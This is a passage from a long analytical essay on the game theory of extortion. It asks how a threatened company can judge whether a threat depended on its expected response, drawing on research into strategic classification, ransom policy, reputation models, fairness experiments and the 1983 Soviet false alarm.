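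The company can also raise the penalty. If it shared evidence with the police so that the extortionist lost 10 instead of 5 when the company refused, the critical rate without a disguise would rise from one third to one half. The lax test in the table, with its α of 0.4, would then be good enough, and the loss would fall from 62.2 to 1.4.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter faking, because audits also accuse some honest applicants. Similarly, a very strict test with α = 0.05 and β = 0.6 costs the company 3.2 per encounter, while a looser one with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 costs 1.4. The looser test is better if its α really is 0.3 against adversaries who are trying, but it leaves little margin for error. When applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best uniform audit deters only some of them from faking, so an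 occasional successful disguise doesn't prove that the company's test is badly set.

The cost of a disguise can also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) criticizes earlier work for treating the cost of manipulation as fixed, when in practice it depends on past decisions. If several companies pay a program that looks like an escaped experiment, someone may start selling copies, and a disguise that once cost 3 might cost 1.

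These disguises are plausible because real blind committers exist. In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. They mention the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had carried out other attacks.

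They also find that a defender does better if it commits to a policy in advance. That policy should be harsher toward the adversaries who are easiest to deter, rather than after every attack, and those adversaries may not be the most aggressive. For the shipping company, this means refusing most firmly where extortionists are most likely to be watching, and accepting that refusal achieves nothing against the rest.

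### Whether adversaries know the policy

Responsive threateners act on the α they expect, which may differ from the real α. Suppose the company's real α is 0.1 but extortionists believe it is 0.4. They all threaten the company, which refuses 90% of them and loses about 88 per encounter. It would have lost less with the lax test, so a strict policy that nobody knows about is worse than a lax one.

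Governments that refuse to bargain with terrorists face the same difficulty. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. According to the survey *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), their answer requires four conditions: the pledge is credible, both sides have all the relevant information, terrorists gain only if negotiations succeed, and the government spends enough on protection to make the operations fail. The survey calls all four suspect in practice. To make the pledge credible, for example, a government might need a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking its word.

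The company clearly gains from publicizing how rarely it pays. It is less clear whether it should also reveal how it recognizes blind committers, since the details would help extortionists disguise themselves. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a reliable defense, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions.

Secrecy can also hurt the party that keeps the secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compare a lender who publishes its rule with one whose applicants have to guess the rule from other people's results. They call the difference in error rates the price of opacity. Applicants change their features just enough to pass, so they gather near the boundary, where a small mistake about the rule changes the decision. Even a good guess can cause many errors, and the lender can't predict them because it doesn't know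 what applicants believe. The difference was large in some of the paper's experiments with loan data, but it can also be negative, which means the lender makes fewer errors by keeping its rule secret.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that people respond to an average of past rules, as students do when they study last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by up to the number of different profiles that people can disguise as a single one.

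Partial disclosure may work better than disclosing everything or nothing. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an employer who announces that an interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. Weak candidates would have to prepare for both, and many would find that too much work. In the same way, the company could announce that it will investigate either how the sender chose its targets or where the program came from.

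But Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people make an effort only if it guarantees success. An extortionist who would accept a 50% chance would prepare only one disguise. If the company then investigated the thing the extortionist hadn't disguised, it would refuse and lose 100, whereas an employer who rejects a badly prepared candidate loses nothing. The research on secrecy counts wrong verdicts, but the company also loses when it correctly refuses an extortionist who guessed wrong about what it would investigate.

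### Whether refusal hurts the adversary

If k is zero, the critical rate is also zero, so any false concessions will attract threats. If k is negative, the adversary gains even from a refusal, so it threatens even a company that never pays. In the model, such an adversary counts as a blind committer even if it has studied the company carefully.

RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) describes adversaries of this kind. A RAND study in the 1970s found that terrorists benefited from kidnappings even when governments rejected their demands, because they got publicity, spread alarm and threw governments into crisis. It also found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and further political kidnappings.

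An adversary can also profit from a refusal by using it to frighten others. The blog post *Blackmail, continued* considers a system that offers people a deal and occasionally puts someone on trial for rejecting it, with a ridiculously harsh sentence, so that everyone else accepts. Announcing in advance that you will refuse doesn't protect you, because the system depends on making an example of somebody. But if everyone refused, there would be no reason to make the threats. An extortionist with 1,000 victims might be glad to publish one company's records if the news persuaded 50 others to pay.

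More recent evidence on kidnapping is mixed. New America finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. Kidnappers took 225 Americans after 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. These totals also depend on how many of a country's citizens travel to dangerous places. Brandt, George and Sandler, in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, instead group countries by how often they make concessions and track kidnappings over time. They estimate that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries.

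Both findings could be right if ransoms make kidnapping more attractive in general but kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach. Every payment would then endanger all foreigners, and no country would protect its own citizens by refusing to pay. The kidnappers would be responding to what countries do as a group rather than to any one country's policy, like the extortionist whose scheme depends on how many of 1,000 companies pay. Neither source shows that this happens.

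### Whether yielding averts the harm

An extortionist who has been paid still holds the records. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) analyze a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if refused or to holding back if paid. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the victim can safely ignore it. If the threatener would benefit and the number of rounds is fixed, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If there is no final round, the victim may keep paying indefinitely, and the threatener holds back only because they expect more money.

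In that case d is much more than the first payment. If the company pays 10 every year and counts each year's payment at 90% of the one before, the total is 100, which is no better than letting the extortionist publish. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in has another hidden cost, since it may encourage other people to make threats. The model already includes that cost through the return of the responsive threateners, so adding it to d would count it twice.

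Payment may also fail to prevent publication. Suppose it works only half the time, whoever the sender is. Yielding then costs 60 on average instead of 10, and the fairly good test saves the company 1.6 per encounter compared with refusing everyone, down from 3.6. If the company still thinks its α might be 0.4 instead of 0.1, it should now use the test only if it is about 98% sure that α is 0.1.

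## Signs in the adversary's conduct during the encounter

The shipping company can most easily get evidence from what the adversary does between the arrival of the message and noon on Friday, and from any traces it left on the way in. These may show whether the adversary studied the company, demanded a sum the company could afford, made sure the threat reached the right people, was willing to bargain, or stood to lose by publishing. Most of these signs show only that the adversary wants the money. They don't show that it would have left alone a company known to refuse, because an adversary that sends the same demand to everyone may want the money just as much.

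### What each sign shows

Server logs might show that an intruder spent three weeks reading the company's files before starting the program. What the intruder read matters more than how long it took, because anyone who wants to steal records needs to find a way in, however the company later responds to the demand. An intruder who looked up the company's extortion insurance, or how it handled an earlier demand, was probably forecasting its response. A responsive threatener can avoid leaving this trace by buying a list of likely payers from whoever did the research. The program then goes to every address on the list, and nothing on the company's servers shows that anyone selected the company.

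If a company could raise 12 by Friday, a demand for 10 suggests that the extortionist calculated what it could pay, while a demand for 10,000 does not. But the size of the demand is direct evidence only of how the extortionist chose the terms, and indirect evidence of how they decided to make the threat. An extortionist who hates the directors and would have threatened them regardless of how they were expected to respond may still ask for as much as the company can pay.

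An extortionist can lose a lot of money by hiding this sign and making the same demand of every target. Suppose there are 100 targets, of which 70 can pay up to 2, 25 can pay up to 10 and 5 can pay up to 50, and each pays any demand it can afford. Demands fitted to each target bring in 640, while the best single demand, 10, brings in only 300. The extortionist still chose 10 by considering what targets can pay, so a uniform demand is weak evidence of indifference to how they would respond.

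A threat can change the company's behavior only if the company reads it, believes it and knows how to comply. An adversary that writes to three directors, attaches a sample of the stolen records and explains how to transfer the money is trying to get a particular response. Someone who only wanted to hurt the company could publish the records without contacting it. Effort to communicate is therefore evidence against malfunction and pure malice. It is much weaker evidence against a blind committer, because the author of an automatic program can write clear instructions once and send them to every server the program reaches. A responsive threatener can't omit the message without giving up the money, but can make the delivery look careless, for instance by leaving a single text file where an administrator is bound to find it.

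If the adversary drops its price from 10 to 6 after a refusal, at least part of its plan was not fixed, and it cares what the company does next. Some blind committers will haggle too, because an extortionist who attacks every company on a list can still take whatever each one offers. Bargaining is also the easiest sign to hide. The adversary can send a representative with no power to negotiate, like the employee who refuses refunds, or use an address that accepts payments and never answers messages. This disguise hurts the adversary only when the target can't pay the full price. With the earlier figures, an extortionist who turns down 6 and then publishes loses 5, which leaves it 11 worse off than if it had accepted.

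If the company knows what the adversary wants, the most useful of the five signs is how much the adversary loses by inflicting the harm. An adversary that wants only money, and loses 5 whenever a target refuses, has a reason to avoid companies that never pay. If it wants something else, a large loss suggests that the threat did not depend on how the target was expected to respond. Someone who risks prison to publish a rival's records may want publication for its own sake, like the most determined of Fearon's challengers.

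A responsive threatener can make the harm look easy to carry out by doing the work in advance. Once the records are on a foreign server and the program is counting down, publishing them may take no further effort or expense. That is all the company would see, although the extortionist considered the full effort and expense when deciding whether to make the threat.

### Why a missing sign proves little

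An adversary whose threat depends on how the target was expected to respond gains by hiding these signs, while one who committed to the threat regardless gains nothing by faking them. Seeing a sign is therefore more reliable evidence than not seeing one.

Suppose 90% of responsive threateners bargain when they have no reason to hide it, and 10% of blind committers do. A company that pays only those who won't bargain then has a false concession rate α of 0.1 and a false refusal rate β of 0.1. With the numbers from the earlier model, it loses just under 1 per encounter. Once responsive threateners learn the rule, most stop bargaining. If only 20% still do, α rises to 0.8, far above the critical rate of one third, and the loss rises to about 28.

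After this change, an offer to bargain still favors a responsive threatener, but by 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A refusal to bargain is now almost useless as evidence, because 80% of responsive threateners and 90% of blind committers refuse. The company can reasonably cite a sign of responsiveness as a reason to refuse to pay, but it shouldn't pay merely because it found no such sign.

### Two motives that produce the same behavior

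It can be impossible to classify an adversary from its conduct, even when it hides nothing. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when a rival model predicts exactly the same observations. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) works through a case based on the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a split and a Responder can reject it.

A Responder who rejects low offers over many rounds may simply dislike unfair treatment, which Clifton says we can also interpret as a commitment against unfair deals. Or the Responder may be building a reputation so that later offers improve. Clifton represents the first motive by F, how much the Responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and the second by I, how much the Responder expects to gain later by rejecting one. Offers are fractions of the pot, and those below 0.4 count as unfair. The Responder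 accepts an unfair offer s only if s is greater than F + I.

Only the sum of F and I affects what the Responder does. Clifton compares a fairness model, with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and a reputation model, with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. In both, the Responder rejects offers below 0.2 and accepts those above it, so a Proposer who starts out thinking the reputation model is 90% likely will still think so after a million rounds.

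The difference matters when the Proposer meets this Responder in a game that both know will never be repeated. Reputation is now worthless, so the Responder accepts anything above F alone. That means anything above 0.15 under the fairness model, which is the true one in Clifton's example, and anything above 0.05 under the reputation model. The Proposer has two offers worth considering:

| Offer | Proposer's share if accepted | Expected share, reputation model 50% likely | Expected share, reputation model 90% likely | Actual result |
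|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Just above 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The Proposer makes the lower offer only if it thinks the reputation model is more than about 89.5% likely (0.85 divided by 0.95). A Proposer that starts at 50% makes the higher offer and keeps almost 0.85, while one that starts at 90% makes the lower offer for an expected gain of 0.005 and gets nothing. Clifton acknowledges choosing the 90% figure to produce a bad outcome, but no amount of watching these games would correct a Proposer that started there.

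The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose making a threat costs 5, and two extortionists each get 10 worth of satisfaction when a company pays. The first gets 8 from the money and 2 from frightening the directors, while the second gets 2 from the money and 8 from the fright. Both threaten every company they expect to pay, so those companies cannot tell them apart, even by comparing their experiences. If a company is certain to refuse, only the fright is left to gain. The first extortionist would get 2, which is less than the threat costs, so they stay away, which makes them a responsive threatener. The second would get 8 and threatens the company anyway, as a blind committer would.

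An adversary's threat against a target known to refuse would show whether its threats depend on the expected response. Clifton's definition allows for this, since it only requires that data from the environment in question can't settle the matter. A single encounter rarely provides the comparison needed, though a record of many encounters might. Clifton adds that the problem is worse in strategic settings because there are more models to consider, including models of how the other side models everyone else, and because some agents deliberately act to hide their private information.

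### Inferring motives from complete knowledge of behavior

More varied observation has a limit if the adversary may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how a machine might learn what a person wants by watching them. They model a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

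The observer still can't recover the reward function, because any reward function fits any policy if the planner is odd enough. Three of Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions apply to an extortionist who publishes after every refusal. The extortionist may want nothing and follow a fixed routine, want exactly what they do and pursue it perfectly, or want the opposite and fail completely every time. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that whatever an observer does on the person's behalf, some possible reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst available mistake.

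Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Their three strange explanations are nearly as simple as any that fit, and reversing both the wants and the planner of a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones because it has to specify many human biases. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

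They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Humans evidently share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

The shipping company's problem is easier in one respect, because a dependence test concerns what the adversary would do and not why. A company that knew the adversary's whole policy could look up the answer and ignore the motive. But the company sees only one threat and has to extrapolate to a case it never observed, which requires some theory of what the adversary wants and how sensibly it pursues those aims. For example, treating a rage-filled message as a clever pose assumes that the adversary is a competent planner, while taking the rage at face value assumes a poor one.

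### How people respond to harm that nobody chose

Experiments on fairness show what people assume in practice. Blount's *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995) compared responses to ultimatum-game offers from another person and from a random device. Camerer and Thaler (1995) reviewed the early research in *Anomalies* and reported that responders reject offers only if they know that the offers are stingy and that the proposer chose them.

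Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, praise Blount for making human and random offers equally generous overall, but criticise other parts of the design. Participants in the human version, but not the random one, decided as both proposers and responders before learning their role, so they had to think about the other side's position. In one version, the experimenters also deceived participants by making the offers themselves, and some participants may have noticed.

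Falk and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 112 students in Zurich. Two players, A and B, started with 12 points each. A took up to 6 points from B or gave B up to 6, and the experimenter tripled any gift. B could then reward A or spend points to punish A, who lost three points for each one B spent. In one version, A chose the first move. In the other, an experimenter chose it by rolling dice in front of B, with odds that matched how often people had made each move in an earlier experiment. Each pair played only once, so B could not get better treatment later by punishing A.

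When A took all 6 points, B's punishment reduced A's total by 8.09 points on average if A had chosen the move, but by 1.43 if the dice had. Of the 33 people who faced a human choice, 55% punished at least one harmful move, compared with 22% of the 23 who faced the dice. Everyone who faced a human choice rewarded or punished at least one move, while 30% of those who faced the dice never did either. Players decided in advance how to answer every possible move. A referee suggested that this could exaggerate the difference, because people might get angry at the dice only after a roll had actually made them lose points.

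People also consider what else the other person could have done. In small ultimatum games that Falk and colleagues describe, the proposer had two options, which were to offer the responder 2 points out of 10 or to choose one alternative split. Responders rejected the offer of 2 in 44% of cases when the alternative was an even split, and in 9% when the alternative was to give them nothing.

People already apply a rough dependence test. They resist when someone chose to treat them badly and mostly put up with it when nobody did, although Camerer and Thaler's "only" is too strong given the 22%. This is close to what the shipping company wants to do. But the experimenters made the source of the harm obvious, and no player had chosen to use the dice. An extortionist who hands the decision to a machine because people forgive machines has made a calculated choice, yet the same intuition would lead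 the company to forgive it. Falk and colleagues note that politicians and business leaders like to say there is no alternative, and an extortionist makes the same appeal by saying that nobody can stop the program.

### Anger as a sign of commitment

People also judge threats by whether the person making them seems angry. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. A house seller who is too furious to accept a low offer may get a better price than a calm one. The economist Robert Frank later proposed that natural selection shaped emotions such as rage to work as commitments.

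Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat more convincing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible* describes the experiment, in which 870 people online proposed how to split $1. Before making an offer, each saw a written demand for either 50% or 70% and a short video, both supposedly from the responder. The same actress appeared in every video, with either a neutral or an angry face. Proposers offered more to the angry face when the demand was for 70%. Her expression made no difference when the demand was for 50%, which people already found believable.

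*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) concludes that angry expressions are honest signals. The experiment shows that an angry face can raise offers, but not that it is honest, since the actress was posing and never had to decide whether to reject an offer. An angry face also raised offers when proposers believed it belonged to a typical responder and not to their own partner. They may have taken her as a guide to responders in general, or the anger may have raised their offers without telling them anything about their partner.

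In *Predictably Angry*, Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) raise the point about actors and test real decisions instead. They photographed and filmed 131 people in Tilburg before telling them they would play an ultimatum game over €9. Of the 69 who were then offered €2, 20 rejected it. Observers in Amsterdam later saw pairs of one rejecter and one accepter and guessed which was which. They were right almost 55% of the time with photographs and 51.7% with videos, and the video result is not significantly better than guessing. For the quarter of rejecters who had become angriest during the game, accuracy was about 60%. Faces do reveal something about who will reject a low offer, but a company that relied on photographs would be wrong almost half the time.

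Related work on anger in bargaining has not replicated well. *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining*, a 2008 study, examined when communicating anger helps a bargainer. FORRT's atlas of replications lists two failed replications of it and one with mixed results. The mixed results were consistent with a small effect in some contexts, but gave little evidence of a large effect that holds across contexts.

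A reliable sign of anger would still mainly be evidence that the threat is credible, since people with violent tempers can choose their victims carefully. Anger might even be evidence that the threatener predicted how the target would respond. Schelling assumed that threateners could commit themselves, whereas *Credible Threats* (2025) explains their commitment by anger and frustration, in a theory that includes the threatener's beliefs. If people get frustrated when they receive less than they expected, an extortionist who becomes furious at a refusal had probably expected to be paid.

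### Malfunction and the false alarm of 1983

An apparent attack may be a fault with no motive behind it, so the target has to ask whether anyone would have done it on purpose. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command center outside Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

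Petrov later explained that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles. A country that strikes first wants to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used, and so few missiles would leave almost all of them intact. Petrov also knew that the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

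Suppose one in a hundred deliberate attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing so few missiles would then multiply the odds of a false alarm, relative to an attack, by 50. This was good evidence because an attacker who opened with five missiles to mimic a false alarm would have risked warning the Soviet Union while it could still retaliate in full.

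The inference depends on an assumption about how a sensible attacker behaves, and Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply that kind of assumption. A reckless attacker might have launched five missiles, and so might a clever one who knew how Soviet officers reasoned, aimed the five at their command centers and planned to send the rest a few minutes later. If officers always dismissed small attacks, an attacker could more easily disguise the start of a large one.

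The number of missiles was also no help in telling a faulty satellite from a real launch by accident or by a rogue crew, since such a launch might involve only a few missiles. This weakness matters less to the decision to retaliate, because the prospect of retaliation could not have prevented an accidental launch, and so holding fire was sensible in both cases. But people living near the targets would still have wanted to know whether missiles were coming.

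The shipping company can reason the same way about a demand that makes no sense as extortion. Spelling mistakes and garbled sentences are weak evidence of a fault because anyone can easily add them. A payment address that doesn't exist, or a program that starts releasing records before its deadline, is much stronger evidence, because an extortionist who faked these would lose the money or the leverage. A careless extortionist might still mistype the address, and the company would then be wrong about the cause, but sending money to that address wouldn't have protected it anyway.

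## Past record and reputation

Suppose the shipping company learns that the same extortionist has already threatened twelve other firms. Those twelve encounters might show how the extortionist treats targets that never pay, which a single encounter can't. But an adversary that expects to make more threats knows that later targets will look at its record, so it may choose its early conduct for the impression it will make on them.

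### How a small doubt creates a reputation

The standard model concerns a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war, which is its standing threat. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyzes a version in which a rival that stays out gets 0 and the chain gets more than 1. In one set of numbers it uses, if a rival enters and the chain shares the market, the rival gains ½ and the chain gets 0. If the chain starts a price war, the rival loses ½ and the chain loses 1.

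The economist Reinhard Selten showed that a chain store can't frighten off rivals in other towns by fighting a price war in one, if everyone knows the chain's payoffs. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market. The rival in the next-to-last town knows that a price war there can't affect the last one, so it enters too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

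Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it does better from a price war than from sharing the market. A strong chain always fights. A weak chain loses money by fighting, but once it shares a market, every later rival knows it is weak and enters. It therefore fights as a strong chain would until only a few towns are left.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong. Rivals then stay out of every town until the third from the end, where one enters. A weak chain fights this rival one time in three, so a price war raises the probability that the chain is strong to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), or 25%. If the next rival enters and the chain fights again, the probability rises to 50%. A weak chain shares the market in the last town. If a rival had entered the fourth town from the end, a weak chain would have fought about 78% of the time, so a price war there would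 have raised the probability only to 12.5%. Rivals would have learned nothing from a price war in any earlier town, because weak and strong chains would both have fought.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get the same pattern without assuming a chain that profits from price wars. In their model, rivals need only believe there is a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, which in game theory means a player that follows a fixed strategy, such as always fighting, whatever its incentives. If rivals were certain that the firm was not a commitment type, they would have no reason to expect even a long pattern of price wars to continue.

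As the doubt shrinks toward zero in Milgrom and Roberts's model, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the chance that one deters later rivals does not shrink to zero. An adversary can therefore be widely feared and have almost no record to study, which is another form of the selection effect in the company's own files.

Even when a record exists, the motive may be unclear. Milgrom and Roberts cite early twentieth-century government studies of ocean shipping, which found that established lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. They add that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to discourage others from entering.

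### What a carried-out threat shows

Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the extortionist is a commitment type that always publishes after a refusal. It then learns that the extortionist published another firm's records. If strategic adversaries publish after only 10% of refusals, the probability of a commitment type rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. If they publish after 90% of refusals, it rises only to about 5.5%.

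A longer record widens the gap:

| Threats carried out, with no exceptions | Probability of a commitment type if strategic adversaries carry out 10% | The same if they carry out 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 6.1% |
| 5 | over 99% | 8.2% |
| 12 | over 99% | 16% |

The company has to decide which column applies, and the record itself is little help. With the earlier numbers, an extortionist loses 5 by publishing and gains 10 whenever a company pays, so publishing is worthwhile if it leads to more than 0.5 extra payments later, on average. An extortionist with many targets ahead, who all follow the news, belongs in the right-hand column. One who is about to retire, or whose conduct nobody hears about, is closer to the left-hand column.

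Even if the company were certain that the extortionist is a commitment type, it still wouldn't know whether the threat depended on how the company was expected to respond. The extortionist may use a program that publishes every time because nobody can stop it, and also have picked each of the twelve firms for its willingness to pay. A record of carrying out threats is evidence about the execution stage, namely that the threat is credible.

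### Threatening companies that never pay

A record of threatening known refusers is evidence about the commitment stage. Suppose two of the twelve firms had publicly refused every earlier demand. In the earlier example, where 2% of responsive threateners mistakenly threatened a known refuser, one such threat raised the probability that the threatener was a blind committer from 5% to 72%. A second raises it above 99% if the mistakes are independent, but often they won't be. An extortionist who never learned which firms refuse will make the same mistake about all of them, so the second threat adds little to the first.

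A strategic adversary can also build this record on purpose if it expects to be around long enough. Suppose companies agree to pay anyone who has threatened at least two known refusers. A responsive threatener loses 5 each time a company refuses, so the record costs it 10, and it gains 10 from each company that pays. If twenty later companies follow the rule, it makes a profit of 190. To remove the profit, the companies would have to demand a record of at least 40 threats against known refusers. In general, if an adversary gains g from each payment and loses k from each refusal, and N later targets rely on the record, the companies must require at least Ng/k such threats. Hardly any real blind committer would have a record that long, so the companies would refuse nearly all of them.

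This adversary behaves like the weak chain, except that it imitates a commitment type both in choosing whom to threaten and in deciding whether to carry out the threat. It threatens individual refusers whatever they do. But it would stop if companies in general ignored its record, so it is still a responsive threatener toward the group.

The company should give more weight to threats that could not have improved the adversary's reputation. If the police seize the extortionist's computer and find demands to firms that never pay, and neither side made those demands public, imitation is a poor explanation for them. Threats made at the end of a career are informative for the same reason, since the weak chain stops imitating when few towns remain, although an outsider may not know that the end is near. The company must also make sure that the record belongs to this adversary, because someone else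 may have taken over the name or be running an old copy of the program.

### Obstinate bargainers

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) add "irrational types", who never change their demand, to a bargaining model in which both sides are otherwise rational. A rational bargainer can then pretend to be one of these types and wait for the other side to give in.

Suppose two sides are dividing a sum and each demands 60% of it. Whoever concedes gets 40%. Money loses 1% of its value for each day of delay, so a side that holds out for another day loses 0.4% of the sum, but gains 20% if the other side concedes. Waiting and conceding are equally good if the other side has a 2% chance of conceding that day, and in equilibrium both sides concede at this rate. As the calculating bargainers concede, those who remain are more and more likely to be obstinate. If 5% were obstinate at the start,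 about 14% of those remaining are obstinate after 50 days, 37% after 100, and all of them after about 150.

A bargainer who demands more builds a reputation for obstinacy more slowly. If one side demands 80% and the other 60%, the same calculation gives a daily chance of conceding of 0.5% for the greedy side and 1% for the modest one, so the greedy side takes twice as long to convince anyone that it is obstinate. Once the modest side had proved its own obstinacy, a greedy bargainer who was only posing would have no reason to hold out, so the greedy side has to make up the difference at the start, by conceding immediately about 78% of the time. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, describe the tradeoff as a choice between a larger share and a faster-growing reputation.

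If only 0.1% of bargainers were obstinate, the greedy side would concede immediately about 97% of the time. This fits Abreu and Gul's result that delay disappears as irrational types become rare. (Two sides that both demand 60% are too evenly matched for this to happen, but either could break the tie in its favor by demanding slightly less, if people might also be obstinate about the smaller demand.)

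Delay can therefore separate obstinate adversaries from calculating ones, but a deadline of noon on Friday leaves little time for it. An adversary may also hold firm because conceding would mean taking a loss. In Pei and Vairo's model, a buyer may offer a price that covers the costs of an efficient seller but not those of an inefficient one, and the inefficient seller never concedes because it would be selling at a loss. An extortionist who owes most of the money to an accomplice may turn down a low offer for the same reason. Even an extortionist who is obstinate about the price may have chosen the victim very carefully.

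### When observers can't see every move

The rivals in Kreps and Wilson's model see everything the chain store does, but a company studying the extortionist's past sees less. If one firm refused to pay and its records never appeared, the extortionist may have relented, or a server may have failed.

This uncertainty lets a strategic adversary cheat occasionally. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Witkowski, 2012) summarizes two relevant results. Fudenberg and Levine (1992) showed that a strategic player can still profit from imitating a commitment type when others see its actions only imperfectly, but that it will lapse occasionally because a single lapse doesn't expose it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed that in the long run these lapses almost surely reveal that it is strategic.

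Suppose a commitment type tries to publish after every refusal, but technical faults stop it 5% of the time. A strategic extortionist also skips some publications to save the cost and blames faults, so it fails to publish after 15% of refusals. If 20 firms refuse and 3 escape publication, a strategic extortionist is only about 4 times as likely as a commitment type to produce that record. If 100 refuse and 15 escape, it is more than 1,000 times as likely. But few extortionists stay in business under one name for 100 refusals, and someone would have to record every refusal, including those after which nothing was published.

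Observers may also have the wrong idea of what a commitment type looks like. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that an arbitrarily small error of this kind can eliminate the benefit of a reputation. In Vong's main example, a firm chooses high or low effort, and customers see only whether the product turned out well. Suppose it turns out well 80% of the time after high effort and 40% after low effort. If customers think the firm might be committed to high effort, and judge the evidence correctly, a very patient firm can earn almost 2 per period. Without that possibility, it can earn at most 1.5. Now suppose customers believe that a committed firm would produce good results 81% of the time. No firm can match that, so over a long enough period every firm looks uncommitted, and even the most patient strategic firm can again earn at most 1.5.

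The error does little or no harm if some behavior could produce the pattern that observers expect. For example, customers might imagine a committed firm that makes a high effort only most of the time, and slightly overestimate its results. A strategic firm can then match their expectations by working a little harder.

For the shipping company, the same mistake could cause false refusals. Suppose an unstoppable program publishes after 95% of refusals, but the company assumes that such a program would publish after 98%, and that a calculating extortionist who always tries to publish would succeed after 95%. If the program fails to publish after 10 of 200 refusals, the company would think the record favored a calculating extortionist by about 26 to 1, even though the program is unstoppable. With one failure in 20 refusals, the mistake would hardly matter.

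Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, questions the commitment types themselves. Modelers simply assume how these types behave, and the strategic players' behavior depends heavily on that assumption. Pei instead studies a seller who is always tempted to cheat and whose cost of honest work is private. Customers' uncertainty about this cost is enough to make a reputation valuable, and every possible seller except the one with the lowest cost gains from the uncertainty. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a high-cost seller can profit from a good reputation by cheating and then rebuild it. Reputations can therefore matter in a population with no commitment types, and extortionists' efforts to seem blindly committed don't show that anyone is blindly committed.

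### Laboratory tests with planted types

Experimenters can put commitment types into a game and see who copies them. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender decided whether to lend, and if so, the borrower then repaid or defaulted. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters gave a few borrowers payoffs that made repaying better. The reputation was for honesty rather than toughness, but the incentive to imitate is the same.

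Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalyzed the data and reported the payoffs for one design. An ordinary borrower got 150 francs (a laboratory currency) for defaulting, 60 for repaying and 10 without a loan. The lender got 10 for not lending and 40 if the borrower repaid, but lost 100 if the borrower defaulted. Lending therefore made sense only if the chance of repayment was at least 11/14, or about 79%. The planted borrowers made up 33% of borrowers in some sessions, 10% in others and 0% in a third set.

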